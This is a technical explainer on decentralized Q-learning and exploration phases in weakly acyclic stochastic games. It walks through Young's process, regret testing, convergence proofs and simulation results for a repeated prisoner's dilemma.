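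Agents in a potential game can reach an equilibrium much faster by taking turns. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) studies an algorithm for such games with a fixed number of steps, which improves one agent's policy at a time. With high probability, it stops at a deterministic ε-equilibrium within 4Φ_max/ε rounds, where Φ_max bounds the potential and is at most the number of agents times the number of steps. Doubling the number of agents therefore at most doubles this limit. But unlike Young's process, the algorithm needs something to coordinate the agents' turns.

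### Better replies and simultaneous moves

An agent may also improve its policy without choosing the best one. A strict better reply does at least as well as the current policy from every state and strictly better from at least one. Every strict best reply is also a strict better reply, so replacing best replies with better ones adds arrows to the graph and removes none. Some games become weakly acyclic only with the extra arrows. Fabrikant and colleagues show this with an extended version of matching pennies, in which each cell lists the row agent's reward first:

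| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Best replies keep the agents in the four cells at the top left forever, but a smaller improvement can lead them to the equilibrium. At (H, T), for instance, the row agent earns 0. Its best reply is T, which earns 2, but X would also improve its payoff, to 1. If it moves to X, the column agent's best reply is X as well, and they reach the equilibrium, where each earns 3.

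Young's process can use better replies with little change. An agent that is not playing a best reply switches to a randomly chosen better reply, again with some inertia.

The definition of weak acyclicity so far allows only one agent to move along each arrow, although Young's process lets several switch at once. This can be an advantage. Arslan and Yüksel construct a game for three agents with a single state, in which the first two agents have three actions each and the third has two. Converted from costs to rewards and with their payoff parameter set to 1, six of its joint actions look like this:

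| Joint action | Rewards | Strict best replies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | agent 2 to (1, 3, 1); agent 3 to (1, 1, 2) |
| (1, 3, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | agent 1 to (3, 3, 1) |
| (3, 3, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | agent 2 to (3, 1, 1) |
| (3, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | agent 1 to (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0, 1, 1 | agent 1 to (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1, 1, 0 | agent 3 to (3, 1, 1) |

Every arrow leads to another row of the table, so agents who move one at a time never leave these six joint actions. Allowing any better reply doesn't help, because no agent has an improvement other than its best reply. But if agents 2 and 3 both switch at (1, 1, 1), each expecting to earn 1, they land on (1, 3, 2), where all three agents earn 0. Agent 1's best reply is then action 2, which leads to (2, 3, 2), an equilibrium where everyone earns 1. With λ = 1/2, Young's process takes this route from (1, 1, 1) with probability 1/4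 × 1/8 = 1/32. If it doesn't, it can try again, because all six joint actions lead back to (1, 1, 1).

Convergence therefore extends to games that have a path to equilibrium when several agents can switch at the same time. The bound p̂ does not apply unchanged to these games, because some steps need more than one agent to switch.

Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024) note in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* that the games obtained by allowing both better replies and simultaneous moves are the largest class in which better replies with inertia are guaranteed to converge. If no path leads from some node to an equilibrium, agents who start there can't reach one by improving their policies. This can happen even when an equilibrium exists and is the best outcome for everyone. Reaching equilibrium in such games requires other update rules.

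### How common are weakly acyclic games?

Researchers have studied this question by drawing agents' preferences at random in games with a single state and no ties. About 37 per cent of large random games have no deterministic equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) proves that nearly all the others are weakly acyclic when there are many agents relative to the number of actions. Games without any cycles, which include all potential games, are extremely rare. Most of the games in which best replies with inertia converge therefore have cycles with exits.

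When two agents have many actions, repeated best replies often end in a cycle. Karelas (2026) studies these cycles in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) cite results on two-agent games that have a deterministic equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games that are weakly acyclic tends to zero under best replies, but to one under better replies. For three-agent games with a deterministic equilibrium, they prove that at most about 1.3 per cent fail to be weakly acyclic in the limit, even under best replies.

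Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer generated games at random and found that best-reply cycles also predict when six well-known learning algorithms fail to converge (*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*).

It is unclear how far these frequencies carry over to stochastic games. One can treat each deterministic policy as a single action in a very large one-shot game, but the payoffs are then far from independent, because two policies that differ in only one state often earn similar rewards.

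One could in principle check whether a particular game is weakly acyclic by drawing its graph. But Fabrikant and colleagues cite a proof that this check is PSPACE-complete for games with a compact description, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They offer a sufficient condition instead, which is that every smaller game formed by deleting some of the agents' actions has exactly one deterministic equilibrium. The routing game meets this condition. A designer who controls the agents' rewards can more simply give all of them the same reward function and discount factor.

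## What is an exploration phase, and how does the algorithm use it?

In Young's process, each agent knows at every update whether its policy is a best reply and, if not, which policies are. An independent learner has to estimate this from its own rewards, which takes time, and the estimates are only useful if the other agents don't change their policies in the meantime. An exploration phase is a period of T steps in which every agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from occasional random actions, and updates its Q-function after each reward. Each agent may change its policy only at the end of the phase.

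### Regret testing

This approach goes back to Foster and Young's regret testing, in which two agents repeatedly play the same matrix game. Foster and Young explain it by representing each randomised strategy as a hat containing a fixed number of tickets, each naming an action. With two actions and ten tickets per hat, there are 11 different hats, ranging from ten tickets for the first action to none.

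An exploration phase is a large number of plays during which the agent keeps the same mixed strategy, which sets the probability of taking each action. On most plays, the agent draws its action from this strategy, but occasionally it picks one uniformly at random. At the end of the phase, it compares the average payoff from following the strategy with the average payoff each action earned when picked uniformly at random. The agent's regret for an action is how much the action's average exceeds the strategy's. If any regret is larger than a set tolerance, the agent picks a new strategy at random, and every candidate strategy must have a positive chance of being picked. Otherwise, it keeps its strategy for the next phase.

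Regret testing can therefore hold agents at a randomised equilibrium, which learners that derive their policies from Q-values cannot do. In matching pennies, when both agents have a half-and-half hat, neither can earn more by always playing heads or always playing tails, so neither has a reason to change. With any other pair of hats, at least one agent could do better and will probably notice if the day is long enough. If both agents then choose uniformly among 11 hats, the probability that they both choose the half-and-half hat is 1/121.

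The agents can't tell when they have reached a near-equilibrium, because they can't see each other's payoffs or actions. An unlucky day can also make them leave it. But Foster and Young prove that the agents take much less time to find a near-equilibrium than to leave it if the days are long and the tolerance and the frequency of calls are small.

The proof's conditions are very conservative. For payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions per agent and ε = 0.1, they require a tolerance of at most about 0.0002, at most one phone call per 76,800 plays on average, and days of at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ plays. The theorem also covers only two agents, but Germano and Lugosi's modified version works in finite games in general.

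### From regret testing to stochastic games

The term "exploration phase" appears in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009), which adapted regret testing to weakly acyclic games with any number of agents. These games have a single state. Each agent has one baseline action, which it plays with probability 1 − ρ at each step of the phase. With probability ρ, it tries one of its other actions. At the end of the phase, the agent averages the rewards it received from each action and lists the actions whose average beats the baseline's by at least a set tolerance. If the list is empty, the agent keeps its baseline action. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline with probability λ and switches to a random action from the list with probability 1 − λ.

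A dissatisfied regret tester may switch to any mixed strategy, good or bad. Agents that use exploration phases switch only to actions that have done better. This makes their search much more direct, but it relies on such improvements leading to an equilibrium.

Marden and colleagues also give a simpler rule without phases. If an agent tries a new action and earns more than its baseline action last earned, it adopts the new action immediately. This works in weakly acyclic games as long as the rewards contain no noise. With noise, one lucky trial could mislead the agent, so it has to average over many trials while the others keep to their baseline actions. Chasparis knew of no other method in this family that could handle noisy rewards. In a stochastic game, a single trial can mislead an agent even if it observes its rewards exactly, because the next state is usually random.

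Arslan and Yüksel extended exploration phases to stochastic games, where an action affects later states as well as the immediate reward. Average rewards are therefore not enough, so their agents estimate Q-functions during each phase. Yongacoglu and colleagues place the resulting algorithm, decentralized Q-learning, in "the regret testing tradition".

### The algorithm step by step

Each agent starts with an arbitrary deterministic baseline policy π and an arbitrary table of estimates Q̂ from some bounded set. All agents' phases begin and end at the same steps, which Yongacoglu and colleagues regard as a form of coordination. At each step of a phase, an agent does the following:

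1. In state s, it takes its baseline action π(s) with probability 1 − ρ. With probability ρ, it draws an action uniformly from all its actions, including π(s).
2. It receives a reward r and observes the next state s′.
3. It updates its estimate for the action that it took by the ordinary Q-learning rule, with a learning rate that depends on n, the number of times it has taken that action in state s during the current phase.

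When the phase ends, the agent revises its policy:

4. It finds its near-best replies, which are the deterministic policies π̂ with Q̂(s, π̂(s)) ≥ max_b Q̂(s, b) − ζ in every state s.
5. It revises π as in Young's process, with near-best replies in place of exact ones: if π is not among them, it switches to a random one of them with probability 1 − λ.
6. It resets Q̂ to some table in the bounded set and starts the next phase.

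For step 3, Arslan and Yüksel suggest learning rates of the form 1/nʳ, with 1/2 < r ≤ 1. The rate for the first visit is then 1, so the first sample of a phase completely replaces the old estimate for that state and action. The old table can still influence the new one through max_b Q̂(s′, b), but this influence fades during the phase. In the matching game with r = 1, an agent's estimate for an action is the average reward that the action has earned in the current phase, so nine hundred matches from earlier phases no longer delay the agent's reaction when its partner switches.

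For an example of steps 4 and 5, take an agent with two states, two actions, ζ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. At the end of a phase it has these estimates:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| **State 2** | 3.0 | 7.0 |

Both actions are near-best in state 1, but only action 2 is near-best in state 2. This gives two near-best replies, (1, 2) and (2, 2), where the first number is the action in state 1. An agent whose baseline policy is (2, 2) keeps it, even though action 1 looks slightly better in state 1. An agent whose baseline policy is (1, 1) keeps it with probability 1/2 and switches to each of the near-best replies with probability 1/4. If it switches to (2, 2), it changes its action in state 1 even though action 1 was already near-best there. The agent can choose between the near-best replies without listing all its policies. It can pick one of the near-best actions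 at random in each state, which gives every near-best reply the same probability.

The algorithm needs the tolerance because noise makes equally good actions look slightly different. Without it, an agent whose baseline action is tied with another would often estimate that the other is better and switch, even at an equilibrium. But the tolerance must be smaller than the value gap ζ̄, or the agent would accept actions that are actually worse. In the matching game ζ̄ is 10, so the tolerance can be fairly large. In general, ζ̄ depends on every agent's rewards and on the transition probabilities, and an independent learner cannot calculate it.

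At the reset in step 6, an agent can carry its estimates over to the next phase, moving only those outside the permitted range back into it. Restricting the estimates to this range ensures that one phase length can be long enough for every table an agent might start with.

Arslan and Yüksel also give a second algorithm, for games in which agents cannot reach an equilibrium through best replies alone but can through better replies. At the start of each phase, the agent draws an "experimental" policy at random from all policies other than its current one. It keeps a table for each of the two policies and updates both from the same actions and rewards, without having to follow the experimental policy. Each update uses the estimated value of the action that the table's policy would take in s′, instead of max_b Q̂(s′, b). If the experimental policy looks no worse than the current one in any state,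 within the tolerance, and clearly better in at least one, the agent switches to it with probability 1 − λ.

In the extended version of matching pennies, the row agent at (H, T) draws X as its experimental policy with probability 1/2 and can then escape the cycle of best replies. The agent must keep a second table, and its search is slower because it examines only one alternative per phase.

### Why agents keep their policies fixed but still take random actions

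The name "exploration phase" is slightly misleading, because agents spend most of a phase following their baseline policies. With two actions and ρ = 0.1, an agent takes its baseline action at 95 per cent of steps, because half of its random draws also pick that action. The next exploration phase begins as soon as one ends, with no separate phase for exploiting what the agent has learned.

Each agent faces a stationary environment during a phase because all agents keep their policies fixed. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't provide this when several agents learn at once. If another agent changed its policy halfway through a phase, the first agent's estimates would again mix rewards earned against two different policies.

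Agents also need to take some random actions while their baseline policies stay fixed. If ρ were 0, an agent would learn only the value of its baseline actions, and all other estimates would stay where they started. Suppose two mismatched agents start with estimates of 0. Their baseline actions earn 0 and the untried actions' estimates stay at 0, so neither agent has a reason to switch and they remain mismatched forever. If the estimates start at 20 instead, even matched agents go wrong. The estimate for the baseline action falls to 10 while the estimate for the untried action stays at 20, so each agent wants to leave the equilibrium. Random actions let agents replace these arbitrary starting values with estimates based on experience. They can also take the agents to states that their baseline policies would never reach.

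However, experimentation by the other agents distorts an agent's estimates. The agent needs the Q-function for the others' baseline policies, but it learns the Q-function for partners who sometimes act at random. Its own random actions don't distort the estimates, because the update is calculated as if the agent acts optimally from the next state onwards, whatever it actually does there. In the matching game with ρ = 0.1, the distortion only shifts the values from 10 and 0 to 9.5 and 0.5, and the better action remains better for every ρ below 1.

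The distortion tends to grow with the number of agents. At ρ = 0.1, a single partner draws its action at random at 10 per cent of steps, but with nine partners, at least one does so at 61 per cent of steps. For games with a single state, Marden and colleagues' theorem limits the probability that at least one agent experiments at a given step. If all rewards are 0 or 1 and the tolerance is 0.5, this probability must stay below 1/8, which limits ρ to about 6.5 per cent for two agents and 1.3 per cent for ten.

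Phases need to be longer when ρ is smaller, because agents try their other actions less often. In a phase of 1,000 steps with two actions and a single state, an agent that follows the rule in step 1 tries its other action about 50 times at ρ = 0.1, but only about six or seven times at ρ = 0.013.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a state

Arslan and Yüksel tested the first algorithm on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. State 1 indicates that both agents cooperated in the previous step, and state 2 indicates that they did not. The state is wrong with probability e.

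One equilibrium is for both agents always to defect. If the agents are patient and the state is reliable enough, there is a second equilibrium in which both cooperate in state 1 and defect in state 2. In state 1, an agent would earn 1 more immediately by defecting, but this would make state 2, where its partner defects, more likely. With these payoffs, cooperating in state 1 is worthwhile if γ(1 − 2e) is at least 1/2.

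This game shows how too much experimentation can hide an equilibrium. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, γ(1 − 2e) is 0.72. If the partner never acts at random, cooperating in state 1 is worth 1.57 more than defecting. A partner that experiments sometimes defects in state 1 and cooperates in state 2, so there is less to gain from being in state 1. At ρ = 0.1 the advantage of cooperating falls to 0.73, and at about ρ = 0.22 it disappears. At higher ρ, even agents with perfect estimates would abandon the cooperative equilibrium.

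For the simulation, Arslan and Yüksel used ρ = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and learning rates of 1/n^0.51. For each phase length, they ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 joint policies. They ran Young's process alongside, with exact best replies and the same starting policies, and recorded how often the two processes had the same joint policy.

| Phase length T | Share of updates at equilibrium | Share of updates in agreement with Young's process |
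|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.527 | 0.341 |
| 50 | 0.784 | 0.617 |
| 100 | 0.928 | 0.630 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.688 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.773 |
| 50,000 | 0.998 | 0.971 |

A phase of ten steps is too short. An agent departs from its baseline policy at 5 per cent of steps, so in 60 per cent of ten-step phases it never departs. It then has to compare its baseline actions with alternatives that it last tried in an earlier phase, when its partner may have had a different policy. In a phase of 100 steps, the chance that it never departs is only 0.6 per cent.

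Agreement with Young's process rises much more slowly, because the learners and Young's process can settle at different equilibria. Suppose one agent always defects and the other cooperates only in state 1. When both equilibria exist, each agent's best reply is to copy the other, as in the matching game, so whichever agent switches first determines which equilibrium they reach. One wrong estimate early on can send the learners to a different equilibrium from Young's process, and both processes then stay where they are. The agreement of 0.688 at T = 1,000 would be expected if the learners and Young's process reached the same equilibrium from 11 of the 16 starting points.

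The reported parameters don't fit these results, though. Arslan and Yüksel give the error probability as 0.3 and don't state the discount factor. With e = 0.3, γ(1 − 2e) is below 0.4 for every possible γ, so the cooperative equilibrium doesn't exist. Both processes would soon reach the only remaining equilibrium, where both agents always defect, and would agree almost all the time. They could not differ at 31 per cent of updates while the learners were at equilibrium for 99 per cent. The simulation most likely used a smaller error probability than the paper reports. The table still illustrates the effect of longer phases, but readers can't reproduce it from the published values.

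The simulation also departs from the algorithm in that its agents did not reset their estimates between phases and had a tolerance of zero. The missing reset is harmless if its only role is to pull estimates back into the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 2/(1 − γ). The estimates started at 0 and the rewards lie between −1 and 2, so the update can never take an estimate outside this range.

The zero tolerance departs from the convergence theorem, which requires ζ to be positive. This probably had little effect here because the game has no ties at its equilibria. For instance, when the partner always defects, defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating in both states, so small errors don't change which action looks better. In a game with ties, agents with zero tolerance could keep leaving an equilibrium no matter how long the phases were.

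## How does the proof reach an equilibrium with high probability?

Young's process reaches an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, but its agents know their best replies exactly. Arslan and Yüksel prove that independent learners can imitate this process closely enough if their exploration phases are long. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The game is weakly acyclic under strict best replies.
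- From every state, some sequence of joint actions leads to every other state with positive probability.
- Each agent's tolerance ζ lies strictly between 0 and the value gap ζ̄, and its experimentation rate ρ lies strictly between 0 and a threshold ρ̄.

The value gap is the smallest non-zero difference between the true Q-values of two actions in the same state, over all agents and all deterministic policies of the other agents. The threshold ρ̄ depends on the game and the tolerances.

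If all agents use decentralized Q-learning, the theorem reaches three conclusions:

- For any δ > 0, there is a phase length T̃ such that, if every phase lasts at least T̃ steps, the joint baseline policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ at every sufficiently late update.
- If the phase lengths grow without bound, this probability tends to 1.
- If the phase lengths grow fast enough, the joint baseline policy converges almost surely to an equilibrium.

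### Learning within one phase

If a phase never ended, random exploration would make each agent try every action in every state infinitely often, and its table would converge to the Q-function against the other agents' behaviour. But a phase ends after T steps, and the time an agent needs to get close to that Q-function may depend on its starting table. That table comes from earlier phases and could be anything in the permitted range, so the proof needs a single T that works for every starting table.

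To show that one exists, Arslan and Yüksel compare two copies of an agent that experience the same states, actions and rewards but start with different tables, Q′ and Q″. Let M be the largest difference between the tables in any entry. When both copies update the entry for (s, a), the reward cancels out, and the new difference in that entry is at most

(1 − α) |Q′(s, a) − Q″(s, a)| + αγM.

This is never more than M, so M cannot rise. It also cannot level off above zero, because each further visit would then pull the entry's difference towards γM or less, and since the learning rates sum to infinity, every entry's difference would eventually fall well below M. The difference between the copies therefore tends to zero. The same argument covers all pairs of starting tables, because the permitted range is bounded and M starts out finite. Tsitsiklis's theorem shows that one copy converges to the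 right Q-function, so all of them do, and at a common pace.

The argument doesn't establish how fast the difference between two copies shrinks. With one state, one action, γ = 0.9 and learning rates of 1/n, the difference takes about 530 updates to halve and about five billion to fall to a tenth of its initial size. With rates of 1/n^0.51, which Arslan and Yüksel used in their simulation, it falls to a tenth after about 160 updates.

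A phase can start in only finitely many states and with finitely many joint baseline policies, so the longest phase length required by any of these combinations works for all of them. With phases of that length, all agents' tables end up close to their limits with high probability, whatever happened before the phase began.

### The effect of the other agents' experiments

Those limits are not quite the Q-functions that the agents need. Let Q be an agent's Q-function against the others' baseline policies, and Q̄ its Q-function against their actual behaviour, random actions included. Let F and F̄ be the right-hand sides of the two Bellman equations, so that Q = F(Q) and Q̄ = F̄(Q̄). Then

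Q − Q̄ = [F(Q) − F̄(Q)] + [F̄(Q) − F̄(Q̄)].

If D is the largest difference between Q and Q̄ in any entry, the second bracket is at most γD, because F̄ is a contraction. The first bracket compares a single step with and without experiments. With probability (1 − ρ)ᴺ⁻¹, none of the other N − 1 agents draws its action at random, and the two cases are the same. Otherwise they differ by at most some constant C, which depends on the game. This gives D ≤ C[1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ⁻¹] + γD, or

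D ≤ C [1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ⁻¹] / (1 − γ).

If the agents have different experimentation rates, the product of the others' 1 − ρ replaces the power.

In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, a partner that acts at random lowers the value of matching from 10 to 5, so C = 5. The game has no future reward, so γ = 0, and at ρ = 0.1 the bound is 0.5, which equals the drop from 10 to 9.5 that the agents experience. In games with several states, dividing by 1 − γ also accounts for experiments at every later step.

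Gao and colleagues turn the bound around to find how much experimentation is acceptable. The shift stays within a chosen limit x if

ρ ≤ 1 − (1 − x(1 − γ)/C)^(1/(N−1)).

For small ρ, this is roughly x(1 − γ) / (C(N − 1)). If C and x stay the same, an agent with nine partners can tolerate only about a ninth of the experimentation rate it could with one.

### When the estimated best replies are exactly right

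The agents don't need perfect Q-values, because they only use them to decide which actions are best. Suppose that every entry of an agent's table Q̂ differs from the true value Q by less than

η = ½ min(ζ, ζ̄ − ζ).

Then the policies that pass the agent's test for near-best replies are exactly its true best replies.

To see that every true best reply passes, take an action a that is truly best in state s, and let b be the action with the highest estimate there. The estimate for b is less than η above its true value, and the estimate for a is less than η below its own. Since Q(s, b) is at most Q(s, a),

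Q̂(s, b) − Q̂(s, a) < Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) + 2η ≤ 2η ≤ ζ.

So a falls short of the highest estimate by less than the tolerance.

No other policy passes. If an action a is not truly best in s, some best action a* has a Q-value at least ζ̄ higher, by the definition of the value gap. The errors can hide less than 2η of this difference:

Q̂(s, a*) − Q̂(s, a) > ζ̄ − 2η ≥ ζ̄ − (ζ̄ − ζ) = ζ.

The agent therefore rejects a. Since a policy has to pass in every state, the two sets of policies are the same.

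The permitted error is largest, at ζ̄/4, when ζ = ζ̄/2. Gao and colleagues use a stricter test that accepts only actions within ζ/2 of the best estimate. For the same ζ, their proof requires errors below ζ̄/8.

This error allowance must cover the error from both the experiments and the limited phase length. Arslan and Yüksel choose ρ̄ so that the shift from experiments alone stays below η for every joint baseline policy. Because there are finitely many of these policies, the largest shift is also below η, and a long enough phase makes the learning error smaller than the remaining difference.

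The simulated prisoner's dilemma shows how conservative the condition is. With γ = 0.9 and a state that is wrong with probability e = 0.1, the value gap is 1. With ζ = 0.5, errors must stay below 0.25. C is about 2.29, so the general bound guarantees a small enough shift only for ρ below 1.1 per cent. Calculating the shift directly raises this limit to about 2.1 per cent.

Yet at ρ = 0.1, the rate in the simulation, agents that learned Q̄ perfectly would still identify every best reply. For example, against a partner whose baseline is always to cooperate, the experiments lower all of an agent's Q-values by 1, which is four times the permitted error but doesn't change which action is best. The condition has to cover the worst case, in which errors raise the value of one action and lower that of another.

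### Entering and leaving equilibrium

A phase is good if every agent ends it with all its errors below η. After a good phase, each agent chooses among the same policies, with the same probabilities, as in Young's process. If the agents are at an equilibrium, none of them changes policy. Otherwise, L good phases in a row take them to an equilibrium with probability at least some p > 0, where L is the length of the longest of the shortest paths to equilibrium. The earlier bound p̂ is one possible value for p.

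The proof divides time into blocks of L phases and chooses T so that each phase is bad with probability at most ε/L, whatever happened before it. All phases in a block are then good with probability at least (1 − ε/L)ᴸ, which is at least 1 − ε.

The condition "whatever happened before it" is essential because learners that made most of their mistakes at a few particular joint policies could get stuck there, even if bad phases were rare on average. The condition also lets the proof proceed one phase at a time. Each phase is good with probability at least 1 − ε/L, and when it is, the agents follow the next arrow of the best-reply graph with the same probability as in Young's process. A block that starts outside equilibrium therefore ends at an equilibrium with probability at least (1 − ε)p.

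Let xₙ be the probability that the agents are at equilibrium at the start of block n. They stay there throughout the block with probability at least 1 − ε, so

xₙ₊₁ ≥ (1 − ε)xₙ + (1 − ε)p(1 − xₙ).

If this held with equality, xₙ would stop changing at

x* = (1 − ε)p / (ε + (1 − ε)p).

The formula shows how accurate learning has to be. The table below gives x* for p = 0.05 and for p = 1/256, the bound calculated earlier for two agents with four policies each.

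| Chance of a bad phase in a block, ε | x* for p = 0.05 | x* for p = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.975 |

Bad phases must be rare compared with the chance of entering equilibrium, because the agents may leave equilibrium when one occurs. If a block contains a bad phase with probability ε, and the agents enter equilibrium with probability p in a block without one, then the guaranteed probability of being at equilibrium, x*, satisfies x*/(1 − x*) = (1 − ε)p/ε. With p = 0.05, blocks that are 95 per cent reliable guarantee equilibrium less than half the time, since the agents may leave about as often as they arrive. To guarantee 95 per cent with p = 1/256, at most one block in 4,865 may contain a bad phase.

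Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that many proofs in the regret testing tradition compare entry and exit probabilities this way. They trace the method to Foster and Young.

Real learners should do better than x*. The recursion assumes that any bad phase drives the agents out of equilibrium, but many errors don't change which policies pass the test, and when an error does, inertia often prevents a switch. The value of p is usually pessimistic too.

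The recursion also shows how quickly the guarantee takes hold. Even if the agents start away from equilibrium,

xₙ ≥ x* (1 − [(1 − ε)(1 − p)]ⁿ).

With p = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, xₙ comes within 0.001 of x* after 132 blocks. Gao and colleagues' theorem requires 19,222 blocks to reach the same level, because their proof assumes only the smallest possible rise in each block. The method of proof therefore accounts for much of the number of phases in their theorem.

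For updates in the middle of a block, the guaranteed probability of equilibrium falls by at most another factor of 1 − ε. A small enough ε keeps this probability above 1 − δ for any given δ, which proves the theorem's claim for phases of a fixed length. If phases grow without bound, they eventually exceed the length needed for any given δ, so the probability of equilibrium tends to 1.

### From high probability to almost sure convergence

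With phases of a fixed length, the guarantee doesn't rule out bad phases continuing to occur, and some may drive the agents out of equilibrium. For the agents to settle permanently, bad phases have to stop. The proof uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma: if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.

Suppose the phases lengthen so that block n contains a bad phase with probability at most εₙ, and the sum ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … is finite. Then, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many phases are bad, with probability 1.

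It remains to show that the agents are away from equilibrium only finitely often. Let uₙ = 1 − xₙ be the probability that they are away at the start of block n. The recursion gives

uₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − p)uₙ + εₙ.

Adding this up over all blocks shows that the uₙ sum to at most (1 + ε₀ + ε₁ + …)/p, which is finite. The probability of being away from equilibrium within block n is at most uₙ + εₙ, so these probabilities also have a finite sum, and the lemma applies again.

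Both results are necessary. If the agents were away from equilibrium only finitely often but bad phases continued, they could still jump from one equilibrium to another. Once the bad phases have ended and the agents are at an equilibrium, they have no reason to leave it.

Arslan and Yüksel impose a stronger condition, that the sum of εₙ/(1 − p)ⁿ is finite. With p = 0.05, the error probability at block 1,000 must then fall to the order of 10⁻²², whereas with εₙ = 1/n² it could be one in a million. The calculation above shows that a finite sum of the εₙ is enough, so the exploration phases need not grow as fast as their proof requires.

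### Why agents can't check the value gap

The theorem guarantees that suitable values of ζ, ρ and T exist, but they depend on the value gap, which an independent learner cannot calculate. With ten agents, ten states and two actions, the gap is a minimum over about 10²⁸ Q-functions, most of which correspond to policies that the other agents may never use. Gao and colleagues' explicit version has the same problem, because it sets ζ to ζ̄/2 and calculates ρ from ζ̄.

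Estimating the gap from experience doesn't solve this either, because no finite amount of noisy data can establish a positive lower limit for ζ̄. If an agent estimates two actions at 10.00 and 9.99, they may be tied, or one may be worth 0.01 more. More data could rule out a difference as large as 0.01, but a difference of 0.0001 would still be possible.

A tolerance above ζ̄ can leave agents satisfied with policies that are not best replies. If they all settle on such policies, they are at an approximate equilibrium, because an agent whose every action is within c of the best true Q-value loses at most c/(1 − γ) from any starting state. With ζ = 0.02, γ = 0.9 and accurate estimates, no agent could gain much more than 0.2 by changing its own policy. But a large tolerance can also prevent the agents from settling at all. If they can leave a cycle only if one agent makes a switch that gains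 it less than ζ, that agent may keep its policy while the others keep cycling forever.

A very small tolerance ζ is more likely to be below ζ̄, but it makes learning slower. In a game with a single state, halving ζ roughly halves the permitted experimentation rate and quadruples the number of trials needed to average out the noise, so phases have to be about eight times as long. Agents could lower ζ and ρ from phase to phase until both fell below their thresholds, but the theorem doesn't cover this because it keeps both fixed. The phases would also have to lengthen quickly to make up for rarer experiments and finer comparisons.

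Arslan and Yüksel prove the same three conclusions for the second algorithm, in which agents compare their current policy with a randomly drawn one, in games where better replies lead to equilibrium. The tolerance must now be below the smallest non-zero difference in value between any two of an agent's policies from the same state, even if neither is a best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this gap is about 0.23 instead of 1. It occurs against a partner who cooperates only in state 1. From that state, always defecting is worth 3.80 and always cooperating 3.57, while the best reply is worth 6.79.

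A more recent algorithm removes the threshold on ρ. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces max_b Q̂(s′, b) in the Q-learning update with the average of Q̂(s′, b) over the agent's own next action, including random actions, so the agent learns the value of how it will actually behave. After each phase, the agent also gradually adjusts the Q-values that guide its actions instead of switching to a new policy at once. For any fixed ρ between 0 and 1, the learners converge in weakly acyclic games if the phases are long enough.

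The learners converge to an equilibrium among agents who all keep experimenting, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Martucci and colleagues find that the experimentation rate and the discount factor together determine whether the equilibria involve only defection, only cooperation, or one of each.

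## What do ergodicity and bounded rewards contribute, and how long must a phase be?

The convergence proof requires every agent to estimate all its Q-values accurately within a single phase. So every state-action pair must occur often enough, and rewards must not be so erratic that a few extreme ones distort the estimates. The required length of a phase depends largely on how often the rarest pair occurs.

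### Why every state-action pair keeps recurring

Under Arslan and Yüksel's reachability assumption, every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of joint actions. No agent has to know this sequence or be able to follow it alone, because random actions will eventually produce it. Let A be the largest number of actions any agent has. During a phase, each agent takes any given action with probability at least ρ/A, so the N agents take any given joint action with probability at least (ρ/A)ᴺ, whatever their baseline policies are.

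Suppose a sequence of H joint actions leads from s to s′ with probability at least κ. The agents then go from s to s′ in H steps with probability at least κ(ρ/A)ᴺᴴ. Once there, agent i takes any given action aⁱ with probability at least ρ/A. If the same H and κ work for all pairs of states, each stretch of H + 1 steps includes the pair (s′, aⁱ) with probability at least

q = κ(ρ/A)ᴺᴴ⁺¹,

wherever the stretch begins. The probability that the pair fails to appear in n stretches is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to 0. Since the same argument applies again after each visit, the pair would recur infinitely often if the phase never ended. With different H and κ for different states, the smallest κ and the largest H give a similar bound.

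### A game in which learning stops

Without reachability, longer phases may not help. An example is Claus and Boutilier's matching game with a second state, "out", added. In the first state, "play", the agents earn 10 each whenever they match. The first mismatch moves them permanently to "out", where every action earns 0. The agents always receive the same reward, so this is a team game and therefore weakly acyclic.

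Suppose they begin in play with mismatched baseline policies, estimates of 0 and ρ = 0.1. With probability 0.905, they mismatch at the first step, earn 0 and leave. All their estimates are still 0, so neither agent has a reason to switch. Later phases don't change this, because each one starts in the state where the last one ended. The agents keep a joint policy that is not an equilibrium, because with γ = 0.9 either could raise its value in play from 0 to 100 by copying the other. This doesn't reduce their rewards while they are out, but it would if someone restarted the game.

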